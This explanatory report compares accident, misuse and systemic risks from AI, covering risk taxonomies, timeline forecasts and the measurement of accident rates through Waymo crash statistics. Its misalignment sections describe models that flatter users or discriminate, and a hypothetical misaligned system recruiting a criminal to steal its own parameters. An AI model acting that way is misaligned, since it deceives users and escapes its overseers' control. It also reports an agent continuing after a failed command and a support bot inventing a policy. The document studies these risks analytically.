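# Accident, misuse and systemic risks from AI: current systems compared with advanced ones

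## What AI risk means, and what separates current from advanced systems

AI risk is the chance that an artificial intelligence system causes harm or helps a person cause it. "Risk" has its ordinary engineering meaning, the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, likewise calls on institutions to act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of each risk.

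If all outcomes are measured in a single unit, such as money or lives, an analyst can calculate the expected harm by multiplying each outcome's probability by its severity and adding the results. Suppose a billing assistant overcharges one customer in a thousand by £20. Over a million bills, the expected harm is £20,000. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a £200 million failure has the same expected harm, but the company would be unwise to treat the two risks alike. It can check the overcharging rate against its own accounts within a month, but it can't check the one-in-ten-thousand estimate by waiting, and a £200 million loss might bankrupt it.

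### From general-purpose models to agents

Most older AI systems did one job each, such as filtering spam or recommending films. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program, analyse images and do much else, and developers adapt the same model to many products.

Developers train these models rather than program them. A large language model, the most common kind, learns from text that software has split into short pieces called tokens. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its first predictions are useless because its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, start at random values. Using a method called gradient descent, the training program compares each prediction with the token that followed, calculates which way to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, and makes a small change in that direction. After training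 on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text sensibly, which requires it to have learned a good deal about the world the text describes.

Post-training then turns this text-continuing model into a product. Developers reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, and they train the model to refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent improvement to techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Programmers don't write rules for individual tasks such as giving medical advice. Developers learn what the model can do by testing it, and users sometimes discover capabilities before they do.

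A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools, with little human involvement in each step. Unlike a chatbot, an agent runs in a loop. The model's output names an action, such as opening a web page or running a program, and ordinary software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model as new input. The model then produces the next action, and the loop repeats until the task ends. If a chatbot gives a wrong command for deleting files, the reader may notice before running it, whereas an agent that makes the same error will already have deleted the files.

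Harm from AI systems falls roughly into three kinds, though researchers dispute the boundaries. An accident is harm from an AI system that no human intended, such as when a health chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose of a children's medicine. Misuse is when a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, such as when a fraudster clones a woman's voice and phones her father for money. Systemic risk comes from the wide deployment of AI across society, and changing one person's or one system's behaviour would not remove it. For example, if every firm in a city has sensible reasons to give its junior office work to AI and does so, school-leavers may find no first job to apply for, and no single firm could have prevented this.

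### What counts as advanced

In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out a working definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They planned for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI with roughly human breadth.) On translation, for example, a system must do as well as the best one in a hundred skilled translators. The paper leaves the novel risks of superintelligence, AI well beyond the best humans, for later work. For questions of risk, an advanced system must also be able to act on its own for long periods.

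The definition works less well as a dividing line, because the abilities of real systems do not rise together. There is also little reason to expect a sharp boundary between current and advanced systems. Shah and colleagues assume that general ability will not jump suddenly as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If they are right, no particular release will mark the arrival of advanced AI, although they set no limit on how quickly the change could happen in calendar time. Placing a system on four scales is more useful: its ability, its autonomy, its speed and number of copies, and who has access to it.

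The best AI systems do well at work that few people can do. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and success on expert-level questions in mathematics and science. Progress has sped up since then, so the systems of December 2026 are more capable.

AI systems still fail at tasks that people find easy. In February, Bengio and colleagues gave examples that included counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. Some of these examples may be out of date, but the group also found that abilities were still uneven after a year of rapid gains.

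This unevenness matters for risk because different harms depend on particular strengths or weaknesses, which an average score across tasks hides. A criminal needs the system to be good only at the task the plan requires. An ordinary accident tends to start with a weakness the user did not suspect, perhaps because the system did so well at something harder.

Autonomy is how long a system can work without a person checking or correcting it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures it by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks a model can complete. According to Bengio and colleagues, systems in early 2026 could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from the spring of 2026, the median expert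 gave even odds that a model would reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, and 2037 among the public.

How much an AI agent can do depends heavily on how easily someone can check its work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 agents will succeed about half the time at fairly difficult software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and would take a person years or even decades. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't go back finishes a hundred steps without error in only about 37% of attempts. A good test lets it find the faulty step and try again, which may explain why checking helps so much.

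The speed of AI systems and the number of copies that can run have no real human equivalent. A trained model is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, while a second human expert takes decades to raise and educate. Shah and colleagues point out that merely automating present human abilities and running them at much larger scale and speed could achieve things qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish. They also expect supervision to become harder at machine speed. Widespread use also makes rare faults common. In February Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. If 700 million people each asked one question a week, and one answer in a million was dangerous, the systems would give 700 dangerous answers every week.

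Some models can be used only by their developer, some are available through paid or free online services, and some are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. The developer of an online service can watch for abuse, restrict a user or withdraw the model, but it cannot do this with a downloaded copy. A developer's restrictions on a new ability are therefore effective only until someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability, and theft of the developer's model parameters could end them sooner.

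A system can move along one of these scales without moving along the others. Connecting a model to an email account and a bank card increases its autonomy in an afternoon but does not change its ability. Publishing its parameters changes only who has access to it, at least at first.

### When advanced systems may arrive

Forecast timelines shortened sharply in November 2026, largely because of METR's investigation into how much AI was speeding up AI research at the developer Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported METR's finding that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI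 systems that then do the same. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, described what she called the naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds and superintelligence follows within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. The first is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. All the authors now think this will probably happen in 2027. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, a standard close to DeepMind's definition but somewhat higher. They give this a 35–65% chance of happening before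 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

They used several methods to estimate the dates. Simple extrapolations of recent trends put the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their fuller model, in which automation speeds up further automation, gives a median of February 2027 when they condition it on METR's estimate, and a later date when they also account for how little acceleration there seemed to be in May. The methods roughly agree, but this offers limited reassurance because METR's estimate, the largest single influence on the forecast, concerns one company and has a wide range. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November below 4%. The group has possible explanations for the miss but no firm conclusion.

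Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not always as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The forecasting group Sentinel had earlier given a range of 2028 to 2050, with a median of 2039, for AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no deliberate slowdown or catastrophe.

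Forecasters have erred in both directions, so their records do not settle how much to discount predictions of rapid progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had predicted too little, superforecasters most of all. Company leaders had predicted slightly too much. The AI Futures Project also expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November the same group judged the acceleration from AI to be five months ahead of that scenario. A planner could reasonably treat 2027 as a serious possibility and still prepare for a later date.

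Predicting when AI will gain an ability is also different from predicting when that ability will have effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect the effects to come more slowly, at the pace of human and organisational change. But some harms can occur without wide adoption. One capable agent with the wrong permissions may be enough, or one copy in the hands of a determined attacker.

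If the November forecasts are even roughly right, advanced systems will arrive before anyone has collected years of records on how they fail. The scientific panel on AI that reports to the UN (2026) warned in July that clear evidence may come too late to use. For now, assessors have evidence about current systems, from counts of past incidents and tests of what a model can do. They also rely on working assumptions, such as that a person will catch most errors before they do damage, or that an attacker will lack some necessary skill. The evidence and the assumptions both come from systems at particular positions on the four scales, and those positions are changing. This raises the question of which parts of a risk estimate will still hold for advanced systems.

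## How risks are sorted into accident, misuse and systemic, and where the sorting fails

Before asking whether a risk estimate will hold for advanced systems, an assessor has to know what kind of harm it describes. A count of chatbot errors, for instance, is little help in predicting fraud. Three questions, asked in order, place most cases:

1. Did a person or group use an AI system in order to cause the harm? If so, it is misuse.
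2. If not, did the behaviour of one system cause it? If so, it is an accident.
3. If not, did it come from the incentives people faced, or from many systems together? If so, it is systemic.

Rents in a city can illustrate all three kinds of risk. If landlords use pricing software to run a secret cartel and tenants overpay, that is misuse. If one landlord's software misreads a figure and doubles a tenant's rent, that is an accident. If every landlord buys a sensible pricing tool and each tool learns to raise rents when the others do, rents can climb although no landlord planned it. That harm is systemic because switching off any one tool would hardly change the rents.

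### How structure joined accident and misuse

In early 2019 most analysts divided AI risks into accidents and misuse only. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) accepted both categories but argued that they focus attention on the last step before a harm, when a person misuses the system or the system malfunctions. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of the culprits.

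"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" compares AI with the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. But on one prominent account, which historians still debate, the railways helped to bring on the war and widen it, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all.

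Zwetsloot and Dafoe called their addition the structural perspective. To test whether it applies, they proposed considering whether harm would have been much less likely if one agent had behaved differently, such as an engineer taking more care or a criminal losing interest. If so, accident or misuse describes the case well enough. If the risk would have stayed about the same, its cause lies in the situation the agents were in. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

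AI can change the situation in which people act. If it helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike, and might escalate early in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this is, but they had a real case of the reverse effect, where existing pressures affect how people build and test AI.

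### The Uber crash under all three headings

In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately switched it off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

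This death counts as an accident under the three questions, because nobody intended it and one car's behaviour caused it. But a safety team that knew only the label could fix the wrong problem. Better vision software would not have saved someone the car had already detected.

Misuse fits less well, because nobody set out to hurt anyone. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe misuse loosely as people using AI unethically, with malice only the clearest case. A critic could argue that testing a car on public roads with its emergency braking turned off meets that description, although it would not meet a definition that requires an intention to harm.

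Whether the crash was systemic depends on whether the test is applied to one event or to a continuing risk. A single engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved this victim, but might not have done much to reduce the risk of such crashes, because a colleague under the same pressure could have switched the brake off a week later, and engineers at rival firms faced the same market. The answer also depends on whether an agent is a person or a company. Uber's chief executive could have relieved the career pressure with one decision, but could not have ended the competition.

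Shah and colleagues, in Google DeepMind's safety plan, give a stricter version of the test. They count a harm as structural only if no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented it. An emergency brake is a safety control, so the Uber crash was not structural by this test.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, avoids the choice by treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. For example, researchers who need publications and reputation may release language models that other people then use for mass misinformation. This misuse has a structural cause, as does the Uber crash, which was an accident. If this is right, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much incentives contribute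 to a particular risk and how much changing them would reduce it.

### How later schemes divide the same ground

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the largest dangers into four sources. The first is malicious use. The second is an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems. The third is organisational risk, which covers accidents like the one at Chernobyl, where complex technology and a weak safety culture combine. The fourth is rogue AIs, which people can't control because the systems are more intelligent than they are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible. It has no category for accidents and treats them, along with races and corporate indifference, as amplifiers that make every other risk more likely and more severe.

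| Scheme | People intend the harm | Nobody intends it, and one system or organisation causes it | Incentives or many systems cause it | Basis for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Misuse | Accident | Structure | Where in the chain of causes to look |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Malicious use | Organisational risks; rogue AIs | AI race | Source of the risk |
| Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | Misuse | Mistakes; misalignment | Structural risks | Which remedies work |
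| Grey and Segerie, September 2025 | Misuse | Misalignment | Systemic risks | Who or what is responsible |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Malicious use | Malfunctions, including loss of control | Systemic risks | How the harm comes about |

The columns make the schemes look more alike than they are. Hendrycks and colleagues place the theft of a model under organisational risks, presumably because a well-run company would have prevented it, even though theft is deliberate. They place the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under malicious use, even though the agents might do things the person releasing them never wanted.

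Shah and colleagues separate mistakes from structural risks partly by time. A mistake comes from a short run of outputs, while a structural harm builds up slowly enough that, in principle, people have plenty of time to counteract it. A market crash that hundreds of trading programs produce together in ten minutes fits neither description well. Shah and colleagues don't claim that their scheme is complete, and they say their four areas are "not a categorization". Bengio and colleagues and Grey and Segerie also warn that their categories overlap.

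### Two meanings of "systemic", and a great many lists

"Systemic" has two meanings in AI policy, and confusing them can make two people appear to agree when they don't. Bengio and colleagues use it, as above, for risks from wide deployment. Their two main examples are disruption to jobs and threats to people's ability to make their own choices. The EU AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, however that harm comes about.

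*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) quotes the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the firms that build on the models.

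The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the explanatory text before the AI Act's articles, gives examples of systemic risks that include discrimination, disinformation, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice names four risks that model providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation.

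A terrorist's use of a model to help make a pathogen is misuse, and a system's escape from control against everyone's wishes is an accident. EU law classes both as systemic risks. Job losses, a standard example of systemic risk in the other sense, are not among the four. The EU definition picks out models that could do large-scale damage, which is a reasonable basis for deciding whom to regulate, but it doesn't identify a cause. Uuk and colleagues note that in finance, systemic risk usually means the collapse of a whole financial system through connected failures.

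Published lists of systemic risks differ even when they start from the same definition. Uuk and colleagues used the EU's definition, searched 1,781 academic documents and kept 86. From these they drew 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. The categories include control, warfare, democracy, the environment and harms to non-humans, which covers animals and any AI that might be capable of suffering. They described what researchers had written and did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible.

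*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and found that writers often use one word for different problems. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to government surveillance, and fixing one does not help with the other.

They recorded three things about each risk: whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after release. They coded 21% of the risks as "Other" because the cause was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between people and AI. A simple rule for assigning blame would have failed on these risks. Only 7% of the frameworks included risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% included risks to the welfare of AI systems themselves. These figures show what authors have paid attention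 to, not how likely each harm is.

### Whether "accident" hides negligence

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argued that both terms misdescribe how an AI catastrophe would happen. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover.) Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, without properly accounting for the harm to other people, and regards this as the default for any technology with large side effects and no regulation. Krueger objects to calling a resulting disaster an "accident" because that makes it sound unpredictable, when the developers should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. "Misuse" is also wrong, in Krueger's view, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk of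 it for a large personal benefit.

Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, disagreed in the discussion under the post. Shah argued that when people call a failure of a company's product an "accident", they tend to blame the company, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. "Structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural risk" was often the better description, because without it people might conclude that developers only need to be more careful and overlook their incentives to be less careful.

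Part of this dispute is about usage, which differs between fields. One participant noted that road-safety specialists are giving up the word "accident" because it seems to excuse drivers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the US government set up a commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the commission assigned plenty of blame in its report. Rob Bensinger observed in the same discussion that replacing "accident" with "recklessness" has its own problem, because researchers who don't feel reckless at work would assume the warning was meant for someone else.

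A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* borrows a more useful scale from law. It distinguishes intent (a person means to cause the harm), oblique intent (they know it will follow as a side effect), recklessness (they know it might follow), negligence (they should have realised it might follow but didn't) and accident (they had no reasonable way of knowing). Asking only whether anyone intended the harm does not distinguish among the last four. In another comment on that post, Krueger found it hard to believe that the Uber engineers did not realise they were making the car less safe. If they did realise, recklessness is the closest description of what they did.

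Krueger's objection is a good reason not to treat "accident" as a judgment of anyone's conduct. It is a weaker reason to drop the word, because an investigator can record separately that nobody aimed at a harm and that somebody was reckless about it. Known side effects are the hardest to classify. Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot knowing that it will make a small share of users ill. The company doesn't sell the product in order to make people ill, so this isn't misuse under the three questions. But Slattery and colleagues define an intentional cause as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and under that definition the harm would be intentional.

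Krueger later explained that the main objection was to the assumption that every risk must be either an accident or misuse. Byrnes came to agree on this point and gave an example. Two countries each order an advanced AI system to win a war, even at the cost of civilian lives. Both systems try to do so, and between them they kill everyone. Cases like this require a third category, because the systems followed their orders but neither country meant to wipe out humanity.

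### Whether misalignment is an accident

Misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against what its developer intended, is also awkward to classify. No human intends the resulting harm, so it counts as an accident under the three questions. But "accident" seems an odd word for something the system did knowingly.

Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew. They define "know" without any claim about consciousness, by asking whether the reason for a harmful output was intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the model or its training. It is enough that researchers could detect it by training a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, even if the model can't put it into words. An extrinsic reason is something in the system's surroundings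 that it had no information about.

One example is a system that jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral but has not said so. Most users would find the joke funny. The reason for the harm is extrinsic, so the joke counts as a mistake. An agent that runs a power grid also makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it did not know that the line needed maintenance.

The definition of misalignment is broad. It covers a lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group, because some part of the model responds to group membership. It also covers a chatbot that flatters its users. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues cite, a model's opinion of an argument matched the user's stated view 80% of the time. Neither case involves a plan or a hidden aim, so a reader who takes "misalignment" to mean plotting will misread any figure for how common it is.

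The same output can also fall under different kinds of risk, depending on why the system produced it. Shah and colleagues class an AI system's advice to put glue on pizza so that the cheese sticks as a mistake, because the system mistook a sarcastic remark for serious advice. If a probe had shown that the model represented the remark as a joke and passed it on anyway, the same advice would probably count as misalignment. An incident report that records only what the system wrote therefore doesn't contain enough information to tell the two apart.

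Bensinger argued for keeping misalignment among the accidents. Suppose someone tries to become a dictator with the help of an AI system but cannot control it, and the system causes a catastrophe of its own. Bensinger counts this as an accident because the would-be dictator's bad intentions made no difference to the outcome, which would look much like any other case of lost control.

On this view, an "accident" is an outcome that no human was trying to achieve, and whether it counts as a mistake or as misalignment depends on what the system knew. The split is necessary because the remedies differ. Engineers can find many mistakes by testing a system under varied conditions, since the system isn't working against the test, but they can't assume that of a misaligned system. The repository lists who caused a risk separately from whether the cause was intentional, so it can easily include an AI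 system as the intentional cause of an outcome no human intended.

### Why the categories are still worth keeping

The strongest practical reason to keep the categories is that they call for different remedies. To keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, Shah and colleagues propose protecting models from theft, vetting users and monitoring requests. For mistakes, they rely on ordinary safety engineering, such as releasing a system in stages or using a separate check, called a shield, to screen its actions before they take effect. For misalignment, they want better supervision during training, backed by security that treats the AI system as an untrusted insider. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer cannot supply. When a case mixes several kinds of risk, Shah and colleagues suggest starting with the remedies for each.

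A commenter on Krueger's post made the same point with guns. An actor firing a real gun he thinks is a prop, a school shooting and a war all involve guns, but the first calls for safety procedures, the second for legislation and the third for diplomacy. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike a gun and that the distinction is useful only in very limited contexts. This reply is somewhat convincing for advanced agents, which, unlike guns, can choose targets. It is less convincing for a hospital deciding whether to spend its budget on checking an AI system's prescriptions or on keeping intruders out of its network.

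The categories also call for different evidence. Operators can measure how often mistakes recur, provided that someone notices them and knows how often people use the system. Criminals change their methods when defences improve, so last year's fraud figures can be misleading. Bengio and colleagues also note that embarrassment keeps some victims of AI-enabled fraud from reporting it. Systemic harm may produce no incident to report, so researchers have to look for it across whole populations, for example by comparing employment in occupations that use AI heavily with employment in other occupations. Misalignment, as Shah and colleagues define it, is a property of the system, so researchers could in principle find it by examining the model alone. For the other kinds of risk, they would also need to know where and how people use the model.

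Because the categories overlap, an analyst cannot find the total risk by estimating a probability for each and adding them up. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own parameters. Adding the probabilities of accidents and misuse would count that scenario twice. It is safer to estimate each scenario's probability once and then list all of its causes.

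## Accidents with current systems and how their rate is measured

Assessors know most about accidents that happen often. With current systems, many of these accidents are mistakes, meaning the system did not know its output would cause harm. Mistakes have several common causes, and a single accident may have more than one.

### Why current systems make mistakes

A model learns from examples, so its behaviour is hardest to predict in situations that neither its training data nor its designers covered. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had designed its driverless cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation first. The designers had not planned for so many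 lights to fail at once, so the requests piled up and cars stood waiting in streets that were already jammed.

Language models also invent facts and state them confidently. In April 2025, Cursor, a programming tool, began logging users out when they switched computers. The company's AI support assistant told them that this was a new policy of one device per subscription. No such policy existed, and some customers cancelled before the company corrected the answer. A model produces likely text, and a new policy is a likely explanation for a sudden restriction. Training can make these errors more common by rewarding guesses. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

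A system can cause harm by following its instructions when the person who wrote them did not foresee how they would work in practice. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X. The company blamed an update, live for about 16 hours, that told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, when users wrote extremist posts, Grok replied in kind. The posts alone don't show whether this was a mistake or misalignment.

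An agent can do lasting damage before its user notices a problem. In July 2025 a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each file the agent moved took the same name and overwrote the one before. The agent made a mistake while trying to carry out the user's request, rather than knowingly disobeying it. It could have prevented the loss by running one short command to check that the folder existed.

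The last common cause is that people use the output without checking it. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank in which the claimant's side had cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The claimant had done the legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. As systems improve, people find it harder to keep checking. If one citation in five is false, a lawyer soon learns to look up every one, but if one in a thousand is false, the lawyer may check for weeks, find nothing and stop.

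These cases show that each kind of mistake happens, but not how often. Calculating a rate requires a count of the mistakes and a measure of total use, including the times when nothing went wrong. Few AI products have both. Driverless cars come closest, because an injury crash is hard to miss and a car records every mile it drives.

### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 crashes instead of just over 1,000. The count includes crashes that injured anyone, inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault.

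| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The Waymo column is fairly simple to produce, since US regulators require companies to report these crashes. The human column takes more work. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They keep only the data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the comparison covers, which exclude freeways.

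The researchers then correct for crashes that drivers never report. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes don't reach the police, so they raise the human injury rate to match. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. They don't correct the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, for which they have no good estimate of how many crashes are missing.

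Because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city, the researchers also weight each area's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The researchers can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Human crash rates rise late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than private cars do, the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo.

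The two rates must also count the same thing, either crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company's records give the second kind of rate. Comparing it with national crashes per mile makes robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are, because the average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles in both rates.

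Even a well-built benchmark of human drivers includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so the 82% figure estimates the effect of replacing the present mix of drivers with Waymo's cars. It doesn't establish that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it can't make that comparison with crash rates because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

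Three papers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* describe Waymo's methods and benchmarks. The latest covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. Waymo calculates its newer figures by applying the same methods to more data, and it publishes the files that outsiders need to repeat the calculation.

Outside researchers have reached a similar result using a different method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Waymo raises the human figures to allow for unreported crashes, whereas IIHS removed crashes from the companies' reports that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of injury crashes 81% below that of human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles,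 and its rate of all crashes serious enough to report 68% below.

The agreement on injuries is good evidence that the advantage is real, although both studies depend on mileage figures that Waymo supplies. The results also vary considerably by city and type of crash. In the institute's study, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own data, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169, a much smaller improvement.

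Deaths are still too rare for a statistically significant comparison over the distance Waymo has driven, so the company reports them only in a combined category with serious injuries. Its cars had about three crashes in that category, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. As a rough guide, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which would be about three over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have about a one in twenty chance of driving that far without a death.

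### The rule of three

Statisticians have a shortcut for judging what a record without failures shows about the probability of failure. Suppose a system goes through n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of failure. Its chance of getting through one trial safely is 1 − p, so its chance of getting through all n is (1 − p)^n.

A high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any rate at which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The highest rate left, called the 95% upper bound, is the one that satisfies

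(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.00

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The equation then becomes −np ≈ −3, and so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a health chatbot answers 300 test questions about medicine doses without a dangerous error, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/300, or 1%. The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

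Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. They asked how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no worse than 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the answer directly:

n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

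A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance in Kalra and Paddock's benchmark. Waymo has now driven nearly that far, which in 2016 seemed out of reach for a test programme, but it did so while carrying passengers, so the evidence built up after the cars were already in service. The benchmark also covers all American roads and every kind of motor vehicle, including motorcycles, so a fair target for city streets would be different.

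The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were ten times safer, deaths would be ten times rarer and the distance ten times longer. Rarity is a much greater obstacle to measuring the risk of catastrophes that have never happened.

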